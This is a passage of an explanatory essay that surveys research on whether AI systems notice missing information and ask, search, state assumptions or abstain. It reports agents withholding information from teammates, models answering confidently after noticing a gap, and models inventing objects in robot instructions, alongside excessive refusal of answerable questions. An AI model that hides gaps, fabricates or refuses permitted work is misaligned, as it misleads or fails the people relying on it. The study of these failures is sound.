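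Finding what is missing from a task seems to take some skill beyond solving the complete task. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis using only problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, scores on the logic puzzles barely changed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score on the block puzzles rose only from 47.3% to 53.8%.

These tests ended in March 2025, and current models would probably do much better. But real tasks can be harder, because they often lack several facts and don't come with a list of questions. If a model picks the right question 90% of the time and a task lacks three facts, it will ask for all three only 73% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

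### Searching, and knowing when to stop

A search takes less effort from the user than a question does, so it makes sense to search first unless only the user is likely to know the answer. But the system may keep searching for an answer that doesn't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones asked about unknown facts (who won the 2030 football World Cup), had a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), or left out something essential (what the capital of Georgia is, without saying which Georgia). The study matched the answerable and unanswerable questions for length and subject so that models couldn't tell them apart by style.

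Xie and colleagues ran nine models with and without a search tool. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, counting requests for clarification as abstention. They report these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 13 points. For most of these models, search did far more good than harm. The more serious problem is that they rarely abstained when the user had left out a detail that search cannot supply, such as which Georgia the user meant. They abstained in 27.7% of these cases without search and 22.0% with it.

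Extra searching also costs money. Xie and colleagues measure cost as the number of tokens generated, plus a quarter of the tokens read, plus 500 for each search. They then divide a system's total cost by its number of correct replies, counting proper abstentions as correct. The average cost per correct reply doubled from 382 to 765 when models could search. When they gave o4-mini a limit of up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling.

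Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an archive contains a document, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it does. If the searches are independent, the chance that the next one succeeds falls from 48% at the start to 37% after one failure, 23% after two and 12% after three. If the system gains 0.8 for finding the document and loses 0.15 for each search, it should stop after three failures. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the search results included pages indicating that a question had no answer. A system could therefore look for such pages as well as for the answer.

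A fixed search limit prevents endless searching, but the system also needs a rule for what to do when it reaches the limit. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes a system that drafts an answer from five passages, estimates its confidence and fetches more passages if the confidence is too low. When it reaches its search limit, it returns the best answer it has. On one set of factual questions, 57.6% of its high-confidence answers exactly matched the answer key, but none of its low-confidence answers did. In that small study, withholding the low-confidence answers would have lost no exact matches.

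### Stating assumptions

Some gaps are too minor to justify a question or a search. If a user asks for a travel plan without giving a format, the model should pick one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models fill such gaps in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked whether the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met the others.

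In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, meaning it reliably did what a developer might have wanted without being told to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) wrongly cites this figure as the rate at which models silently make up omitted facts and answer anyway.

The models were best at guessing unstated requirements about format (70.7%) and much worse at guessing those that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Good guesses were also unstable. When developers updated a model, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The later of two GPT-4o versions, for instance, was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. But developers can't just state every requirement, because accuracy on stated requirements fell by up to 19%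 as their number grew.

These results concern preferences and conventions. A model can learn from its training that most people like a summary at the top, but not how much a particular dog weighs. For missing facts, an assumption is useful mainly if the system states it where the user will see it. A dog's owner can spot a wrong weight if the system writes "This assumes that the dog weighs 10 kg", but not if it only writes "give 50 mg". Even a stated assumption is a poor choice if the user can't check it, or if someone will act on the answer before reading the assumption.

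### Giving a less specific answer

A system can also give the part of the answer it is sure of. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers with a different day and month for Albert Einstein's birth each time, but always the year 1879. The model could answer "1879" instead of guessing a full date or refusing.

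To teach this behaviour, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question about when or where a well-known person was born or died. They found the most specific answer that at least 16 samples supported, which might be a date, a year or only a century, and trained the model to give it. If the samples were usable but had nothing in common at any level of detail, they trained it to say "I don't know". They added other kinds of question to help the model apply this behaviour beyond dates and places.

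They score a correct answer by how much it narrows down the possibilities. If Ω₀ is the range before the answer, Ω is the range that remains and Ω* is the narrowest possible range, the score is

ln(Ω₀ / Ω) / ln(Ω₀ / Ω*)

For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the narrowest is one day. A correct day therefore scores 1, a correct year about 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and a refusal scores 0. If a model is certain of the year and has a chance p of knowing the exact date, giving the date scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model should give the date rather than the year only when p is above about 77%.

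The table shows average scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates, before training | Dates, after training | Places, before training | Places, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | −34.1 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | −12.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | −19.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Before training, three of the four models would have done better on questions about dates by refusing them all than by answering as they did. After training, all four did better than if they had refused every question, for both dates and places. For Gemma, the largest model, the cruder method of cutting every answer down to the year, without any training, worked better on dates than training did, scoring 29.9.

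The training also made some of Gemma's answers worse. Ellinger and Groh compared the original and trained models' answers to kinds of question that the training had not covered. Under one of their measures, the original model's answer was better in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of these, the original had abstained and the trained model gave a wrong answer. The training target is whatever answer the model gives consistently, so the training also can't correct a date that the model consistently gets wrong.

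A less specific answer has to be specific enough for its purpose. The year of Einstein's birth is enough to work out roughly how old he was in 1905, but not to plan a celebration of his birthday.

### Reporting what is missing

If the system can't fill a gap, it should report the gap in a form the recipient can use. A person can read a sentence of explanation, but software has difficulty classifying "I'm not certain, but it may be 50 mg" as an answer or a refusal. A separate field with a fixed set of values, like the choice between "answer" and "abstain" that Setiawan gave models, makes the distinction clear. Other fields can list assumptions and missing information, which methods such as Jain and Garimella's could identify.

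Explicit reports matter most in a chain of agents. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without producing any hard error signal. Suppose a manager asks whether to renew a supplier's contract. A search agent collects documents, a second agent summarises them and a third writes the recommendation. The search agent finds everything except the latest safety inspection, and sends this message with the documents:

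| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Partial: enough to compare costs, not enough to recommend renewal |
| Found | Current contract, delivery record, this year's prices |
| Missing, essential | Latest safety inspection report |
| Missing, not essential | Next year's prices |
| Already tried | Contract folder and inspection archive |
| Request outstanding | Asked the safety officer for the report; no reply yet |
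| Assumption | Prices will stay the same next year |

The summarising agent shortens the documents but copies these fields unchanged. The writing agent can then compare costs, state the assumption about prices, and explain that it can't recommend renewal until the safety officer sends the report. Without the message, it would receive a summary of good prices and prompt deliveries, with no sign that anything was missing, and would probably recommend renewal.

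The "already tried" field prevents the next agent from repeating the same searches. It also helps a reader judge whether the report is unavailable or the agent looked in the wrong place. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "confident false missing" and "filing with a request outstanding" among the failures of agents that each hold private information. In the example, an agent that wrongly reported the inspection as missing could cause a false refusal, and one that wrote the recommendation without waiting for the safety officer could cause a bad answer.

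Designers can enforce parts of such a format. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed rules that check each handoff between agents, including whether the required fields are complete. Such a rule can reject a message that has no list of missing items, but it can't detect whether a list is incomplete. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a module that looks for errors in the messages between agents and asks for clarification to resolve them before the next agent builds on them.

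A strict format can itself cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors made by AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a model with 14 billion parameters. Depending on the test, between 22% and 57% of the errors occurred because a model did not produce its output in the required format. Newer models follow formats more reliably, but it is still sensible to use few, simple fields and to treat an unreadable status as a gap instead of assuming there is no problem.

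### Agents that don't ask or don't tell

Studies of failed multi-agent systems give some idea of how often gaps go unreported. Many use MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure that a team led from the University of California, Berkeley drew up in 2025. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises results from about 1,600 records of seven systems at work. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, and withholding information made up 0.85%.

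The second figure may be low because, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* points out, the team's agents shared a workspace and so had less to withhold. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same list to small models, including on tasks that split the necessary facts between agents, and found information withholding in 18.5% of conversations. The earlier figure is a share of failures, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. After training that rewarded useful exchanges of information, the models proceeded without asking for clarification less often, but they withheld information at almost the same rate (18.7%). Teaching agents to ask may therefore not teach them to volunteer what they know.

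*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed debates between models and compares systems that differed in only one respect on the same questions. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made it more common for a debate to fail after an agent abstained. So when one agent reports that it doesn't know, the system would do better to look for the missing evidence than to add more agents. This advice applies to questions like these, whose answers a search can find.

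### Interruptions, delays and unattended tasks

The main objection to asking is that it interrupts people. Users who have to answer five questions before getting a short email may prefer to write it themselves, and those who see too many pointless questions may stop reading them. A system can limit the burden by searching first, combining its questions into one message and leaving out any whose answer would make little difference. It can also include a provisional answer based on a stated assumption, so a user who agrees with the assumption doesn't have to reply.

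Delay is a bigger problem when someone other than the user knows the answer. If the safety officer takes two days to send the inspection report, the manager may miss the renewal deadline. The writing agent can deliver the cost comparison at once and add the recommendation later, if it makes clear which part is unfinished.

An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. Suppose an administrator tells it to delete old files from a shared folder but doesn't define "old". If the agent stops at once, it gets nothing done that night. If it deletes everything more than a year old, it may destroy records that the company has to keep. It can instead list the files that are more than a year old, state that it assumed a one-year cut-off, and wait for the administrator to confirm before it deletes them. This follows OpenAI's advice to fill in details while controlling side effects, and the agent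 refuses only the step that nobody can undo.

None of these remedies helps unless the system notices the gap. Misleading context appears complete, so the system has no reason to ask or search again. A system that notices a gap should still refuse when the user can't supply the missing fact, further searches are unlikely to find it, and any assumption or less specific answer would be useless or unsafe. If the dog owner has no scales and can't estimate the dog's weight, the system should decline to name a dose and suggest that a vet weigh the dog.

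## Whether models can tell that information is missing, and whether they act on it

A designer who relies on a confidence threshold assumes that the model's confidence falls when the context is inadequate. A separate check on the context adds little if that assumption holds, but otherwise the threshold will let through confident answers that the model has no basis for giving. A model may also detect that information is missing and still answer, so designers need to know how often models refuse when they detect missing information.

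### Whether confidence falls when a question has no answer

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Most of the models answered 150 questions of each kind. Wagner sorted the questions into answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

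Wagner compared two sources of information, the model's output confidence and its hidden state. Output confidence came from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and the model's uncertainty about the first token. The hidden state is the set of numbers inside the model after it reads the question and before it starts to answer. For each source, Wagner trained one simple classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and another to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The table shows the classifiers' AUROC scores.

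| Model | Confidence, right or wrong | Confidence, answerable or not | Hidden state, right or wrong | Hidden state, answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

For most of the models, confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer at all. Larger models did no better, and the largest had the lowest score. The hidden state separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly.

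The scores for confidence were low partly because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Their confidence was about as low on the ones they got wrong as on the unanswerable ones, so confidence levels for answerable and unanswerable questions overlapped heavily. A system needs to distinguish questions it would get wrong from unanswerable ones if it must choose what to do next, such as whether to call a stronger model. If it only has to decide whether to answer, it doesn't need to, because it should refuse both.

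### What the hidden state detects

The near-perfect scores for the hidden state also call for caution, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in subject and vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words of each question, with no language model, scored 0.87. Some models could also report the problem when asked whether they could answer correctly. Replies scored 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

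Wagner therefore ran a harder test with CREPE, a collection of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner sampled 500 of those and 500 sound ones. The wording of these questions was a much weaker clue to a false premise, with a score of 0.59. Classifiers that used confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, so the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Classifiers that used the hidden state fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and a simpler method based on the average difference between the two kinds of question reached 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether a premise was false worked less well, with scores of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth.

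The hidden state therefore contains some information about flawed questions that confidence does not, but much less than the SelfAware scores suggest. Neither dataset includes retrieved passages, but Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested passages about invented news events.

The information is useful even at this reduced level. When Llama 3.1 8B was simply asked to answer 120 CREPE questions with false premises, it challenged none of the premises. When the prompt also told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but it also challenged 57% of 120 sound questions. In one case it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Wagner then had the system add the instruction only for the 35% of questions whose hidden states most strongly suggested a false premise. The model missed more than half of the false premises, challenging 42%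 of them, but it challenged only 14% of the sound questions. The share of its challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the tripling of precision that Wagner reports.

### Two thresholds instead of one

If confidence and answerability are different things, a system can set a threshold for each. Wagner's policy answers only when

s_A ≥ τ_A and s_C ≥ τ_C

where s_A is the answerability score, s_C is the confidence in the drafted answer, and τ_A and τ_C are the two thresholds. The designer can then limit two kinds of error separately. Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to release at most 50% of its wrong drafts, and required 90% assurance that it met both limits. One set of questions determined the thresholds, another verified the limits, and a third measured how many of the model's right answers the system still gave.

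The third set contained only 16 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The two-threshold policy gave 12 of those answers (75%), while a single threshold on confidence gave 5 (31%). When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 different divisions of the data, the policy passed verification in 68 of them, and it gave 59% of the right answers on average.

The policy passed for only two of the five models in the main test, and no model passed when the limit on wrong answers was stricter than 50%. Wagner also tried combining the two signals into a single learned score, much as Joren and colleagues combine confidence with their sufficiency label. With Llama, this gave 13 of the 16 right answers, one more than the two thresholds gave. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using both signals than for giving each its own threshold. Separate thresholds are still useful in practice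 because they let a designer report how often a system answers unanswerable questions without mixing in its ordinary mistakes.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

Another approach is to train a model's confidence to respond to missing evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measure how sufficient a context is by how often a particular model answers correctly from it. If x is a question together with the evidence available, its sufficiency is

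p\*(x) = P(the model answers correctly, given x)

A context can be sufficient for one model but not for another. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, however, sufficiency depends only on the question and the context.

The model's confidence before it answers, c(x), has to meet two requirements. It has to be calibrated, and it has to change with the evidence:

c(x₂) − c(x₁) ≈ p\*(x₂) − p\*(x₁)

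A model's confidence can be well calibrated without showing whether the model has enough information. Suppose a model never answers a question correctly with one or two of three passages, but succeeds 90% of the time with all three. If it reports 30% confidence in every case, it is perfectly calibrated, because 30% is its average success across the three cases. But a system can't use that confidence to decide when to stop searching.

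The training method, SuffiCE, starts with several versions of each question, each with different pieces of the evidence. The model answers every version ten times. It then sees each version again and has to choose between answering and seeking more information. Training adjusts the probability that it chooses to answer until that probability matches the share of its ten answers that were correct. The researchers tested three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and Kimi K2.6, a larger open model, on two sets of medical diagnosis cases and on questions from MuSiQue that each depend on three supporting passages.

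Before training, confidence rose with every useful passage, even if the passage didn't make an answer possible. On questions where each fact leads to the next, confidence was 71% when the context held the first two passages, although the model succeeded only 6% of the time. Training reduced this confidence to 16%. In a medical case about a newborn with a blocked bowel, Qwen3.5 9B named the right disease in 40% of its attempts from the history and an X-ray, and in all of them once it also saw a biopsy. Before training, its confidence was 99% without the biopsy and 100% with it. After training, its confidence was 51% without the biopsy and 97% with it.

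Ranking improved unevenly. For Kimi K2.6, AUROC rose from 0.686 to 0.844 on one set of medical cases but only from 0.750 to 0.787 on MuSiQue. Better confidence estimates also don't make up for a model's weakness at the task. When a system answered only the 30% of MuSiQue questions it was most confident about, training raised its accuracy from 45.3% to 56.2%, so it was still wrong on more than four in ten of them.

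Li and colleagues also trained a version on only complete evidence. That version did worse on every measure, which suggests that a model has to be trained on incomplete versions of a task to learn how missing evidence affects its chances of success.

For multi-model systems, the most useful result is that one model can estimate how likely another is to answer correctly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on records of how often Kimi K2.6 succeeded, predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi could, without seeing any of Kimi's answers. A 4-billion-parameter version did much worse. A separate model can therefore check the context and estimate the chance of a correct answer before any model answers, which removes part of the disagreement between the two camps. However, the incomplete contexts were complete cases with parts withheld, and the method has not been tested in live conversations.

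### From detection to refusal

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested how often 20 frontier models abstained when they should. The questions came from 20 datasets and lacked details, rested on false premises, had unknown or subjective answers, or depended on outdated information. Making models larger helped little. Further training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers mostly train such models.

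Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on questions with retrieved text. One set asked for short answers, and the other, with 1,506 examples, required models to work with several documents. For the short-answer set, the researchers introduced defects into 100 questions that all their frontier models had answered correctly, so the difficulty of the original questions could not explain a failure. Models had to either answer or return a code for the type of defect, and on the short-answer set a refusal counted as correct only if the code was right. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both benchmarks as evidence that even frontier models do not abstain reliably, but the models in these tests are now well over a year old.

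A model that answers a question with missing information may have overlooked the gap, or noticed it and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, distinguished these cases by having another model read the reasoning as well as the answer. On such questions, Qwen3 30B identified the problem in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 21.1%. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model identified it in 45.3% and abstained in 18.6%. Both models missed the gap about half of the time, and when they noticed it, they still answered in about 60% of cases.

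A model can recognize that information is missing and still answer, as Li and Gu (2026) show in *AbstentionOPSD*. In their example, a user asks for the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone that charges 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't give the rate for the first sixteen. A reasoning model often points out within a few sentences that the first rate is missing, then assumes one, calculates for thousands of tokens and gives an exact price. In their test, Qwen3 4B identified the problem in nearly four fifths of the unanswerable questions and answered 42.7% of those anyway.

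Models tend to notice missing information early. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found that they needed at most about the first 25% of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and that the rest was often redundant. The paper also compared six pairs of open models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary instruction-tuned version. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the pairs. The results support the finding from AbstentionBench with newer models, though the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

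The researchers also gave some of the questions to people recruited online and analysed the results from 83 of them. The participants recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and they spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models abstained less accurately than the participants and tended to write more on unanswerable questions than answerable ones.

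### Why a model answers after detecting a gap

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models show an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it by abstaining. The usual explanation for this failure is that developers train the models mostly on problems that have solutions and reward them for reaching one, so the training includes few examples of abstaining. More recent studies have looked for the point inside the model where the information about solvability is lost.

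Training a model to refuse unsafe requests probably doesn't help it decline impossible problems, according to *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026). Du and Hu tested models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on impossible problems in mathematics and code, such as finding the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. A single direction in the hidden state separated possible from impossible problems before the model began to answer. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one that controls safety refusal, so a model can represent a problem as impossible without triggering the refusal behavior it learned in safety training. Pushing the hidden state along the first direction made the model more or less likely to treat a problem as invalid, depending on which way it was pushed. Pushing it in random directions had no such effect.

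Nguyen and colleagues studied the competition between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it with the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

Δ(x) = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ was zero or more for 27% of the unanswerable questions, although it was clearly lower for these than for answerable ones.

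The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Models process text in successive layers, and the components that promote answering tended to act in the earlier ones. Those that promote abstaining mostly acted near the end and were often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated false refusals, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the researchers amplified the abstaining components a thousandfold.

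A small classifier that used these components directly as input made better decisions than the model. It was 81% accurate, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and it reduced false refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply a smaller drop in answers to unanswerable questions, from about 30% to about 25%. The classifier therefore mainly reduced excessive caution, although the paper focuses on hallucination. It also improved decisions in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

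### Making models act on what they detect

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain, which worked for the small models in Setiawan's test when all the evidence was missing. When Gu and colleagues told their models to check for missing information before solving a problem, abstention more than doubled. Permission to abstain is simpler to follow than a stated level of confidence, which models may not follow.

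Judge-Then-Solve, a training method from Gu and colleagues, requires the model to state first whether the question is answerable and, if it isn't, to stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers gave the model 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and receives a score for each. A right answer or a proper abstention earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal of a solvable question lost 1 point. There were also rewards for format, consistency and length. This scoring teaches the model to abstain when information is missing, but discourages it from abstaining because a problem is too hard, since refusing a solvable question scores lower than answering it wrongly.

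Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models on the payphone problem alone. They kept an unchanged copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain from the rest. The model in training, which did not receive this instruction, wrote 32 attempts at the problem, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to the instructed copy's. After ten rounds, the model behaved much as if it had the instruction, even on questions about history and graduate-level science.

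The table compares both methods with the untrained models and with a prompt. The two studies used different mixes of questions, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Method | Insufficient information: abstained | Sufficient information: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | Untrained | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Prompt | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% |
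| Qwen3 30B | Untrained | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | Prompt | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Untrained | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | One example | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 47.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompt | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | One example | 85.9% | 89.1% |

A prompt gave Qwen3 30B most of the benefit that Judge-Then-Solve did. After training, the model detected only 72.9% of the gaps, but it acted on 99.3% of those it detected. When a model reliably acts on the gaps it detects, the remaining errors come from gaps it missed, and a separate check on the context could still help with those.

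Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often requests lack information. Based on the DeepSeek model's figures, if 20 of every 100 requests lacked information, Judge-Then-Solve would prevent about 14 unsupported answers and lose about 4 correct ones. If only 5 lacked information, it would prevent about 3.5 unsupported answers and lose nearly 5 correct ones.

The one-example result looks less surprising if the model could already detect the gap. Li and Gu trained a classifier on the hidden state of Qwen3 4B before the ten rounds, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions about as well after them as before (AUROC 0.955 and 0.957). But the share of questions that the model answered despite an identified gap fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. When the researchers put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, the gain disappeared. False refusals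 rose from none to 3.2% of answerable questions. The method also worked less well on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the prompt alone did better.

Since the models usually notice a gap early and then keep going, another option is to reward them for stopping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* scores each attempt as

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

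Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 12 sentences scores about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 before abstaining, it scores about 0.63.

In four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reward raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by about 9 points, probably because it also discouraged reasoning that the model needed. Rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, so the clearest benefit of the extra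 term is that it saves computation.

These methods require access to the model's weights. A team that can only see the text of the reasoning could use a method from *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method uses a list of 102 phrases that signal missing information, such as "without the details". Every 250 tokens, the system divides the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and stops the model if the ratio exceeds a limit.

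To set the limit, the team runs the model on ordinary, solvable problems and records the highest value each run reaches. With 99 runs and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 95th-lowest value. The chance of wrongly stopping the model on a new problem of the same kind is then at most 5%. Because the team sets the limit using only solvable problems, it doesn't have to anticipate how users will phrase incomplete requests. But the method depends on the model mentioning the gap, so it can't catch a gap the model has missed.

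### Frontier models and robot instructions

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers can't inspect the hidden states of closed frontier models and can usually observe only their replies. Wagner's models had at most 14 billion parameters, those that Li and Gu trained had at most 8 billion, and those that Du and Hu studied had at most 70 billion. Gu and colleagues report that a group of closed and open models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they solved complete questions well.

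The broadest recent test of frontier models, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), gave six models photographs of scenes with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions. Some of the 6,069 instructions referred to an object that wasn't in the picture, such as a rubber duck. Others were ambiguous, such as one to move "the wooden block" when there were several. The rest included impossible tasks, contradictions and requests that required a sense the robot lacked.

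The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and the robotics model on 16.5%. Across all six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was missing and 2.6% when the reference was ambiguous. GPT 5.4's most common failure was to choose one of several possible objects without asking. In another 430 cases it invented an object or target. Three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained at similar rates, and allowing more reasoning lowered those rates. This extends the earlier finding about reasoning to a newer family of closed models. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help a model devise a plausible plan or workaround when it should stop.

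The errors behind the 2.6% figure are not all serious. If a user wants any wooden block moved, a robot can reasonably pick one, and stopping to ask would be a nuisance. If the user asks for "the medicine" and there are two bottles on the table, the robot should ask. The test counts a guess as an error in either case because it measures only whether a model acts or abstains, not how much harm a wrong choice would do.

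On 1,000 of the instructions, telling the models in the prompt when to abstain raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for the robotics model and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini. Adding examples raised the rates slightly further. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues don't report how often the same prompt would make a robot refuse an instruction it could safely carry out. That rate could be high, since the prompt that made Llama challenge false premises also made it challenge more than half of the sound questions.

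## Whether agreement between models shows that the context is enough

A model that overlooks a gap in its context gives no warning, but other models may answer the same request differently and so expose the gap. The Cooperate and Compete methods have other models criticise or challenge one model's answer. A simpler system has several models do the task separately and refuses if too few of them agree. How useful this is depends on why the models agree, which may be because they have all read the same passages.

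### Agreement as a refusal threshold

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested the simpler system with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered each problem once without seeing the others' work. The system chose the most common answer, and its confidence score was the share of models that gave that answer.

| Test | Accuracy, no refusals | Coverage, at least three agree | Accuracy, at least three agree | Coverage, all four agree | Accuracy, all four agree |
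|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 45.8% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

The four models' most common answer was right on 478 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and wrong on 22. Requiring three models to agree would prevent 15 of the wrong answers and lose 14 right ones. Requiring all four to agree would prevent only 5 more wrong answers and lose another 41 right ones.

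Agreement was less reliable on the other subjects. The panel was unanimous on 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and 6 of those answers were marked wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct but in a format the grader did not recognise, so the true accuracy on the unanimous questions was about 85%. The other four were real shared errors. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

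These benchmarks consist of complete questions, so they test whether models that agree tend to be correct, but they don't test whether models disagree when information is missing.

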